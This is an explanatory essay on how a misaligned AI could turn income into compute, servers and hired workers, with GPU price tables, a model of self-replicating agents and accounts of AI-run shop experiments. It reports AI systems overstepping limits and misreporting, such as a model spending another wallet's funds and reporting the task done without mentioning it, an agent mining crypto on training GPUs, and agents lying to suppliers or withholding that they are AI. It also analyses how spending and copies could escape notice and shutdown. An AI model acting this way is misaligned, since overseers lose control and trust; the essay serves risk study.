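# How a misaligned AI could turn income into compute, property and hired labour, and what stands in the way

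## What does it mean for an AI to turn income into power?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers define the term slightly differently, and the philosopher David Thorstad collects several definitions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a system's goals misaligned when they are undesirable from a human point of view. Joe Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned only when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives, so an ordinary malfunction would not count. Misalignment comes in degrees on either definition. Thorstad's mildest example is a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea.

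Misaligned behaviour already occurs. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that several of its models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" during cybersecurity tests, including gaining internet access and getting into other organisations' systems. Those models were working as AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that acts with little supervision. Agents can run code or place orders, and an agent that can place orders can spend any money it has.

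### Why money might matter to an AI

The usual argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. Its best-known advocates are Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources among the proposed intermediate goals and treats them as a form of power, because they increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever those are. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) makes the same point about money.

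The examples in this literature are often mundane. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI that is assigned to clean a factory and is far more likely to succeed if it can amass the necessary inputs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a supply-chain system that comes to favour having backup suppliers and its own computers, because both help it respond when something goes wrong. Neither system has to want to dominate people in order to seek these resources.

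Something similar happened on a tiny scale in June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The coding task involved paying fees on a test network, which the model could not do because it had not been given a funded wallet. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model found someone else's wallet and spent from it without permission. The tokens had no real-world value, and this was one of the grounds in the model's logged reasoning for treating the spending as acceptable.

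Thorstad thinks the convergence argument proves much less than its advocates need. Even if money would help an agent achieve a goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue money, let alone by any means. He writes that he could find plenty of uses for a bank's money but would not rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. The model in the wallet case did overstep, but over worthless tokens, so the case is weak evidence of what a model would do with real money at stake.

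This dispute is about whether an AI would seek money, and how hard. A separate question is how much the money would help an AI that already has an income and a use for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states a limited result. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to a system without some resource and Π₂ the set open to it with that resource. If Π₂ contains every plan in Π₁, and the old plans keep their value and cost nothing extra, then the best expected value attainable in Π₂ is at least as high as in Π₁.

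That claim is modest, since "at least as high" allows for no improvement at all, and the result leaves open whether the system would use its new options well. The conditions matter too, particularly for a buyer that humans would stop if they knew about it. Money that no seller will accept adds no plans, and a purchase that leads someone to investigate the buyer may remove plans that were available before. Income therefore takes a further step to become power, if power means being able to bring things about even when other people try to prevent them.

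### The five steps of conversion

Conversion is the name used below for the steps from money received to something the AI controls and can use. There are five:

1. Money received: a sum arrives somewhere that the AI can give instructions about it.
2. Money spendable: the sum can reach a seller in a form the seller takes.
3. Purchase accepted: the seller agrees to deal with this buyer.
4. Thing delivered and controlled: the goods or the service arrive and do what the AI directs.
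5. Thing usable against opposition: they go on doing it after someone who is able to interfere has decided to.

A rented server provides compute, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialised chips called GPUs, which are usually rented by the GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. Suppose a misaligned AI can operate an account that has received $500 of income. It can't rent a server with that money if a bank or an exchange freezes it, or if the cloud company doesn't accept that form of payment. Even if the payment can go through, the company must still agree to serve the customer. It may run a customer check, a procedure for finding out who a buyer is and what the purchase is for (banks call it know-your-customer, or KYC).

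Suppose the company accepts. Within minutes, the AI gets a login and can run programs. It controls the machine only as long as the company allows, since the machine is in the company's building and the company can cut the power. If somebody complains and the company suspends the account, the AI has no other machine to use. Qu, Zhao and colleagues observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that shutting down the one host an AI depends on can disable it however much money it has.

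Now suppose the AI pays a courier $60 of the same income to collect a parcel of computer parts and leave it in a storage unit across town. The courier is a hired worker, a human paid to act for the AI, knowingly or not. Again, the money has to reach him in a form he can use. Acceptance works differently because the decision to take the job may rest with one person with a van. He might ask who the customer is and what is in the parcel, or ask nothing. Delivery is less certain than with the server. He has to turn up, take the right parcel and leave it in the right place, and the AI knows only what he reports or a camera shows. Who controls the parts afterwards depends on who rents the storage unit and who has the key.

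Then the police ask the courier about the job. He can tell them what he carried and where he left it, and he can turn down the next errand. The $60 paid for one trip across town when he had no reason to refuse, and it doesn't secure his help once he has one.

A server runs whatever programs it receives until its owner turns it off, whereas a hired courier can change his mind and will remember the job. Unlike the courier's work, the server's output can also be turned back into money. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that, without being instructed to, an experimental agent called ROME took GPUs meant for its own training and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by doing computations. This shows an AI system going from compute towards money, but ROME had not bought the chips, so the case does not show whether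 an AI could get past a seller.

### Outside any organisation, or inside a firm

How hard each step is depends heavily on whose money the AI is spending. Two settings recur throughout the subject.

In one, the AI operates outside any organisation and has no lawful owner. Its main handicap is that it is not a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that the law allows to own property, sign contracts and be sued. It can hold the password to an account, but it cannot be the account's lawful owner or the tenant of a storage unit. A human or company has to be named instead. If a company is named, a careful seller or bank may ask for its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the register. They ask largely because of shell companies, which do little or no business of their own and often hold assets for someone else. If an AI with no lawful owner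 really controls the company, naming any human as the beneficial owner would be false.

In the other setting, the AI spends the money of a firm whose people have delegated purchasing to it. The firm is a legal person with bank accounts, a credit history and suppliers that have long accepted it as a customer. An AI with access to the firm's accounts can therefore receive money, spend it and have sellers accept it with little extra setup.

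An AI agent with access to its operator's cloud account can spend money quickly. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a May 2026 case in which an operator had given an agent direct access to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. To scan a small hobbyists' network, the agent rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and AWS later reduced it to $1,894. The article comes from a minor trade site and deserves some caution, and the problem it describes is a missing spending limit rather than a misaligned AI. Still, the agent did not have to persuade AWS of anything, because its operator was already a customer.

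The inside AI will probably find it easy to buy things but hard to keep them, at least once a human at the firm looks closely at what it bought. Everything it buys belongs to the firm, so managers can cancel the order, return the goods or revoke the login without anyone's permission. To keep a server for its own ends, the AI would have to keep it from the people who own the contract. The outside AI's main difficulty comes earlier, in finding a seller that will deal with it.

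### Four events that make up notice

"Someone would notice" is too vague an answer to whether a human looks closely at a purchase, because noticing involves four separate events. A purchase is recorded when it leaves an entry somewhere. It is flagged when a person or an automatic system marks it as odd. Someone understands it when they correctly work out what it was for and who was behind it. Finally, someone with the authority to intervene acts on it.

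An ordinary card payment shows how far apart these can be. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* recounts how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, spent part of a weekend writing code with an AI agent. His account topped up its balance automatically in steps of $1,000, charging his card without further approval. He found out when he happened to check his phone at dinner. Until then the charge was only a record. The payment itself had worked exactly as the account's settings allowed.

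Jenkins acted only because he looked at the sum and thought it odd for one weekend. He worked out that part of it came from agents drifting from the task he had given them, then moved simple work to cheaper models. Many of his employees have spending limits and need approval to exceed them. Such a limit can flag a purchase before the money is spent, but Jenkins had none himself.

He was also spending from his own account, where $1,000 stands out. A large firm can take much longer to flag spending it has already recorded. Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, relays a Financial Times report about an Amazon project that used an AI model to match authors with product listings. The project cost $1.8 million, 860% over its budget, which implies a budget of less than $200,000, and the overrun went undetected for five months. Amazon objected that such cases are small and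 isolated. They are small for a company that takes in more than $180 billion a quarter, about a hundred thousand times what the project cost, but that is also part of why the overrun could go on for so long.

A purchase can be flagged without anyone understanding why it was made. Engineering mistakes caused the Amazon overruns, and Jenkins blamed much of his bill on his agents' errors. A manager who finds a strange AI bill will probably assume it was another mistake, and will nearly always be right. If a misaligned AI had run up the bill on purpose, the manager might correct the budget without investigating further.

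The wallet case of June 2026 left a better record than most purchases do, because the log held the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The model reported the job as done without mentioning whose funds it had used, and even with the log, OpenAI discovered the spending only on 25 September, 91 days later. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* adds that the discovery came during a review of older models' activity. OpenAI then introduced safeguards against internet access in similar tasks. OpenAI could read the log because it had built the model and was running the test. A bank or cloud company on the other side of a sale would normally have to work out what kind of buyer it was dealing with from only the payment, the customer's details and some record of use.

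## How much compute, equipment and labour does a given income buy?

An AI that funds its own operation has to cover its running costs before it can buy anything else. Qu and colleagues start from this point in describing a "self-sovereign agent", a persistent AI system that pays for itself and keeps planning and acting without ongoing human participation. They don't focus on misalignment, and they assume that a developer has set the agent's top-level goal, such as earning steady revenue, and that the agent does not rewrite it. But a system with a goal nobody intended would have the same running costs.

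### Four levels of self-sufficiency

Qu and colleagues place agents on four levels:

1. A tool-assisted agent depends on a human sponsor for its accounts, computers and means of payment. The sponsor can end it by stopping the program or revoking its logins.
2. An economically self-sustained agent holds its own funds and earns enough to pay for the services it uses, but it still runs on one host or through one account.
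3. A replication-persistent agent can rent more machines, copy its keys, instructions and memory onto them and carry on there, so losing one machine doesn't end it.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent also changes its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change. It tests each change first and reverses those that make things worse.

To reach the second level, an agent has to break even. If R is its revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is the revenue it can expect on average, the condition is:

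E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference means running the AI model. The other costs are outside tools and services, rented computers and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

Two figures in the paper give a rough sense of how much compute an agent's income could buy, although they come from different systems. Luis Benavides reported that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The developer MiniMax reports that one of its models can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent with those figures would have about $32 a week left for tools, fees and failed attempts. The revenue and the running cost are both self-reported, and a fairly small drop in revenue or rise in costs would turn the $32 into a loss.

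The condition concerns average revenue, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money in a bad month. Qu and colleagues therefore have their agent keep reserves. An agent that only just breaks even has nothing left to spend on more compute, equipment or labour, however high its income.

The third level requires new copies to start faster than other people shut old ones down, which the paper writes as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. Even when this condition is met, the copies can all die out. Suppose each copy starts 1.2 new copies a month on average, and people shut copies down at an average rate of one per running copy per month. The average number of copies then grows, but if starts and shutdowns happen independently, a line that begins with one copy has an 83% chance of eventually dying out (1 ÷ 1.2, a standard result for such processes). Starting with ten copies reduces the chance to 16%.

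Real shutdowns would probably not be independent. A cloud company that recognises one copy may close every machine on the same account, and copies that share a wallet all stop when it runs out of money. Meeting the condition also takes money, because each new copy needs somewhere to run.

Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Newer models may well do better. They also point out that benchmarks rarely measure revenue and cost together, so a job counted as a success may have lost money. Small early errors accumulate over long jobs, and an agent that edits its own memory or strategy can break something that used to work. Existing agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets mostly depend on issuing joke coins, and a platform can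 end that income by changing its policy.

The paper still calls self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. It argues that an agent could be profitable in one narrow line of work, or for part of the time, without being good at everything. Central control by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer but not impossible. This is a reasonable case that such agents could exist, but it doesn't settle how much one could do, which depends on the size of its surplus and what the surplus buys.

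### What three incomes buy

Suppose three AIs have $10,000 a month, $1 million a year and $100 million a year respectively to spend after covering the costs of earning it. An AI whose costs take 80% of its revenue would need revenue of five times these amounts.

Compute is the easiest item to price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2023, at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At that rate, renting one for a year (8,760 hours) costs $25,842. The newer B300 was $10.85 an hour, or about $95,000 a year.

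Equipment prices are less certain. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gives $200,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight H100s. That is exactly eight times its price for a single chip, so it seems to leave out the rest of the machine. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* gives $400,000 or more for Nvidia's own eight-GPU system. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives $25,000 to $35,000 for a single card in July, without a server. All three companies sell GPU rentals, so they have some reason to make buying look expensive, but $400,000 is the safer figure for a complete machine.

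Wages vary much more than chip prices, so the labour figures show only the rough scale. They are based on an assumed rate of $25 an hour for ordinary contract work, or $50,000 for a 2,000-hour year. At $50 an hour, the same income would buy half as much labour. Each column below shows what the AI could buy if it spent its whole income on that one item.

| Income | H100s rented all year | B300s rented all year | Eight-GPU H100 servers bought per year | Full-time workers |
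|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a month | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| $1 million a year | 39 | 11 | 2.5 | 20 |
| $100 million a year | 3,870 | 1,050 | 250 | 2,000 |

The rental figures would differ with another seller or another week. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53, well above the $2.74 that customers in a transaction index were paying. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists AWS at $5.97. At that price, $1 million rents 19 H100s for a year instead of 39. When S&P Global Energy launched daily GPU price assessments in December 2026, it attributed such gaps to differences in chip generation, provider, type of service and contract.

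According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, H100 rents rose by 35% between January and late October, and rents for the H200, a later version with more memory, rose by 160%. An AI on a fixed income could therefore have rented well under half as many H200s in late October as in January.

Anyone who buys a server also has to pay to house it. Companies that don't own a data centre can rent space in one, which is called colocation. If space and electricity together cost $300 per kilowatt a month, a server that draws about 10 kilowatts costs $3,000 a month to house. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that AI demand had pushed up colocation prices, so the $300 figure may be too low. On these numbers, buying a server becomes cheaper than renting eight H100s at $2.95 an hour each after about 28 months, if rents don't change and nothing breaks.

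The AI earning $10,000 a month could pay to house three servers but would need 40 months to save up to buy one. With $1 million a year, an AI could buy and house one server, rent eight more H100s all year, and hire seven full-time workers.

### How these amounts compare

For comparison, a large AI model with a trillion parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about that many parameters in 2025, and newer models may be larger. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026), so the model needs 13 H100s, or in practice two eight-GPU servers. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces quality somewhat but lets the model fit on one server, with a little memory to spare.

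One such server rents for about $17,200 a month at $2.95 per GPU-hour. The smallest income could therefore run the compressed model for only about 18 days a month, which might be enough for the part-time operation that Qu and colleagues have in mind. With $1 million a year, an AI could run four compressed copies or two full ones continuously. With $100 million a year, it could run about 480 compressed copies or 240 full ones.

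This assumes that the AI has a model to run on the machines, either a copy of its own parameters or an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters.

A cheaper way to get work out of an AI model is to pay for its output by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes how cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made token prices plunge during 2026, even as GPU rents rose. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that producing a million output tokens with an open-weight model on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35, provided that the hardware is always fully used. At those rates, $10,000 covers about 29 to 83 billion tokens.

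A small AI would struggle to keep a server that busy, so it would probably do better to buy tokens from a company with many customers. But it would then get only the output, while the company keeps the machine, sees the requests and can stop answering them.

Even $100 million a year buys little compute compared with what the largest sites hold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Assuming a round 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including its share of cooling and networking, 3,870 H100s use just under 6 megawatts, or 0.6% of Colossus 2's power.

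The biggest customers also spend far more on computing than any of the three AIs could. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing are due to reach $3.1 billion a month, so $100 million would cover about a day. Google's deal with SpaceX is worth roughly $920 million a month, so the same sum would cover a little over three days. SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour each, and the richest of the three AIs could afford to rent less than 5% of them.

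An AI with $100 million a year would have little chance of outspending the companies that build leading models. It could still pay for hundreds of copies of itself working around the clock, or for 2,000 employees, and that could be a lot of capacity for a purpose that doesn't involve competing with those companies.

### Where more money does not buy speed

Compute often isn't available in any amount a buyer wants at the listed price, although the division so far assumes it is. The first obstacle is the minimum purchase, which affects the smallest buyer most. The AWS offer of H100s at $5.97 an hour each comes in blocks of eight, which customers pay for in advance. A block costs $47.76 an hour, so $10,000 covers less than nine days. Other sellers rent out single GPUs, but a single GPU cannot hold a large model.

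A buyer with enough money may still find no chips to rent. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis described on-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long commitment, as sold out for every type of GPU. Customers who already had some would not give it up, even after prices rose. As late as September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero". A shortage like this can stop even the $10,000 buyer, who wants only four or five chips.

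Large orders of new hardware were also slow to arrive. CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported in June that an order for 1,000 GPUs took 12 to 15 months, although the delivery date it gave, the second quarter of 2027, implies a somewhat shorter wait. Only the $100 million buyer would place such an order. Sources disagree widely about smaller quantities. GMI Cloud gives 6 to 12 months for H100s, while Fluence gives two to three weeks. Someone buying one or two servers might find a reseller that has them in stock.

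Renting hardware that someone else already owns can be much faster. In October, SMM's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* described a customer in China leasing 128 H200 units with delivery in about 20 days. The hourly conversion in SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* shows that each unit is a server with eight GPUs, so the customer got 1,024 chips. The rent came to about 195 million yuan a year, or $28 million at seven yuan to the dollar. An AI with $100 million a year could afford three such deals, but it would have to reach them before other customers, who took this batch and another of 256 servers within about a week.

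The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden market surplus in November, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays the details. Sellers were offering faster delivery to clear stock, and an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% in a few weeks. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

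The surplus may not extend to the largest orders. Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig* (2026) reports Elon Musk's claim that rents were rising significantly for big, well-networked groups of chips and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000. Musk's company rents out large groups, so he has an interest in making this claim. But the two products do differ, as tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* explains. Some jobs need many chips that can exchange data quickly, while others divide into independent pieces that can run on small groups.

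If Musk is right about the threshold, all three AIs are below it, where renting is cheaper, since even $100 million a year rents fewer than 4,000 H100s. Separate copies of a model can also easily be divided among smaller clusters. At the H100 price, the shortage of large connected clusters would start to limit an AI somewhere above $130 million a year, or at a lower income if it wanted thousands of chips for a few months to train a new model.

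A few weeks of falling prices is weak evidence of a lasting change. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported in early December that the main rental indexes had stayed fairly stable, and that most of their data comes from specialised GPU-rental companies rather than the giants that dominate demand. In October the rental company Nebius still expected to sell all its 2027 capacity, according to 고 in *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*.

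Contract length becomes a separate difficulty at around $1 million a year. NOWnews describes the market as mostly long private contracts, which short-term price movements usually don't affect. Some of November's discounts were on leases of three to five years, which the head of one AI company agreed at up to 20% below October's average price. An AI that rents 39 H100s for three years commits itself to about $3 million, and the seller has good reason to ask whether it will still be paying in the third year. But SiliconANGLE (2026) found in April that some businesses pay above the current rate for a long contract to be sure of getting chips. An AI with $10,000 a month can avoid a long commitment by renting by the hour, if any chips are available.

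The supply of memory chips limits what an AI can buy at every income, because GPUs and their servers can't work without memory. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that supplies will stay tight through 2027. One Nvidia workstation card rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000 in August 2026. The lowest-earning AI considered here would now need seven weeks' income to buy one, up from less than four. Large technology companies protect themselves with long-term supply agreements, but smaller buyers, probably including one that buys 250 servers a year, have less bargaining power.

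Electricity is the last of these limits that an AI would reach as its income grows. An AI with one or two servers gets electricity as part of the space it rents, and an AI that rents compute relies on the cloud company to supply it. With $100 million a year, an AI could buy 250 servers a year, which would need 2.5 megawatts before cooling. Each further year of buying would add another 2.5 megawatts. The AI could try to lease that much capacity, but it would have to compete with other customers. S&P Global estimates that the world will need over 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just for the GPU servers that manufacturers expect to ship.

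If no landlord had room, the AI would have to pay for a building and a grid connection, which require permits and applications. Phillips also describes growing regulatory resistance to AI construction. A buyer with $100 million a year might therefore rent thousands of GPUs within weeks but wait a long time for its own building.

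## How well have AI systems handled money and purchases so far?

An AI with plenty of income can still waste it. It would get the most from the three incomes compared above by looking up prices, ordering sensible amounts and remembering what it already has. When researchers gave AI agents real money to run small businesses, the agents often did none of these things.

Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, an AI safety startup founded in 2023. It tests agents by giving them "real tools and real money" (quoted in AP, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*, 2026).

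### A vending business in an office

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The trial lasted a month, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025).

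Claudius was good at finding suppliers, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful items. But the shop lost money. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. Anthropic reported that the shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15.

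Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. One customer pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were employees. Claudius announced that it would drop the codes but was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An AI that makes this mistake fails at the first step of turning income into compute, property or labour, because it never receives the money.

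The experiment couldn't test whether an outside seller would deal with an AI. Claudius's email tool did not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs staff also restocked the fridge, so they knew what Claudius was ordering.

Employees could also correct Claudius, though this didn't always help. On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that the person didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. By the next morning, it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that it couldn't do this, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The episode ended within about a day, and Anthropic could not explain exactly what had triggered it.

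The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the two companies moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave it a customer database and a web browser, and let it always see what it had paid for each item. They also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

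Adding a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash, helped less. It set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. In one message, it misstated the amount left to reach a $15,000 revenue target by $64.

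Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. An AI with enough money to run hundreds of copies of itself could get more work done, but the copies might be poor at catching each other's mistakes for the same reason.

Anthropic still did not let Claudius pay for anything itself, so that a human would check every purchase. Employees also stopped some of the agents' worse plans. Cash was ready to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions months ahead until an employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

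In both cases somebody noticed the plan in conversation before it cost anything. Few businesses have customers who watch the management this closely, and many of these customers were trying to trick it for fun. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the setup, and the reporters found their own ways to get goods for free.

### A shop and a café with real bills

Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, much more freedom to spend. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Luna, which runs on a Claude model, manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

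Luna found decorators through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It also applied for a loan. In job interviews, it did not always mention that it was an AI. It told one candidate only after she remarked that she couldn't see its face because its camera was off.

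Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The company can overrule the AI, and people there handle personnel matters, including pay when Luna cancels a shift.

The shop has done badly. After about five months, just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which draws on reports by T3n and Spiegel. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about $20,000.

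The real loss is probably larger than the missing $40,000. If the takings went back into the budget, Luna had paid out just under $60,000. Five months' rent cost $37,500 and the AI cost $20,000, which left at most $2,500 for stock, decorating and two full-time wages. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some of the bills from outside the budget. The table below includes all the main costs except stock, with wages at the $25 an hour assumed earlier.

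| Andon Market over five months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Takings | $20,000 |
| Rent | $37,500 |
| Running the AI | $20,000 |
| Two full-time workers (assumed wage) | $41,700 |
| Loss before the cost of stock | $79,200 |

The shop's takings work out at about $130 a day. Luna had calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, but on these figures rent, wages and the AI alone cost about $660 a day. Luna had also predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

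Running Luna cost $20,000 over five months, or about $5.50 an hour around the clock. That is over five times the $1 an hour that MiniMax gives for one of its models. In terms of Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, inference alone used up all of the shop's revenue.

Some of Luna's problems were ordinary shopkeeping mistakes. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It also scheduled too few staff for busy weekends until the team talked it through.

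Luna was a lenient and forgetful manager. etailment reports that it gave no warning for 27 late arrivals. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it first needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the workers checked that it did.

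Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge. AP reports that Mona set up contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. These tasks require outsiders to agree to deal with the buyer, and Mona completed them quickly.

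Mona was much worse at deciding what to buy. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. She said Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of that window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

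By May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Landymore blames the loss on needless supplies, but AP reports that much of the money went on one-time setup costs, which is more plausible because supplies such as napkins cost little. Setup costs can't explain the later results. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

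The over-ordering was easy to notice because people worked in the café and had to store the deliveries. A rented server involves no deliveries, so an AI that forgot it had already rented one might keep paying for it until somebody read the bill.

An AI with better memory and tools would probably waste less, as Claudius did in the second phase of Project Vend. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. A misaligned AI might not have that weakness. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. AP reports that an agent in an earlier vending simulation promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

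A company sponsored the AI in all of these businesses. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop and employed its workers, and the founders say they monitor every interaction. The agents are therefore at the lowest of Qu and colleagues' four levels, dependent on a sponsor that can end the business at any time. Their record is decent evidence of how an AI performs inside a firm, but it gives little idea of how an AI with no lawful owner would fare, or whether either kind of AI could hide a purchase.

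RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, came closer to testing an AI acting on its own. Some of its tasks involved acquiring resources, and the models of the time were weak at passing identity checks. Those results are too old to show what current models can do. Tests of this kind also cannot establish how a real seller would behave, since a seller may ask further questions or close an account weeks after opening it.

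### How much paid work an AI can do

An AI might avoid the cost of a shop by selling its own work online. The best measure of this is the Remote Labor Index, which Qu and colleagues cite. Scores on it have risen a good deal since they cited it.

The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. A few projects cost over $10,000, which raised the average to about $633.

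An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the human's. At launch in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

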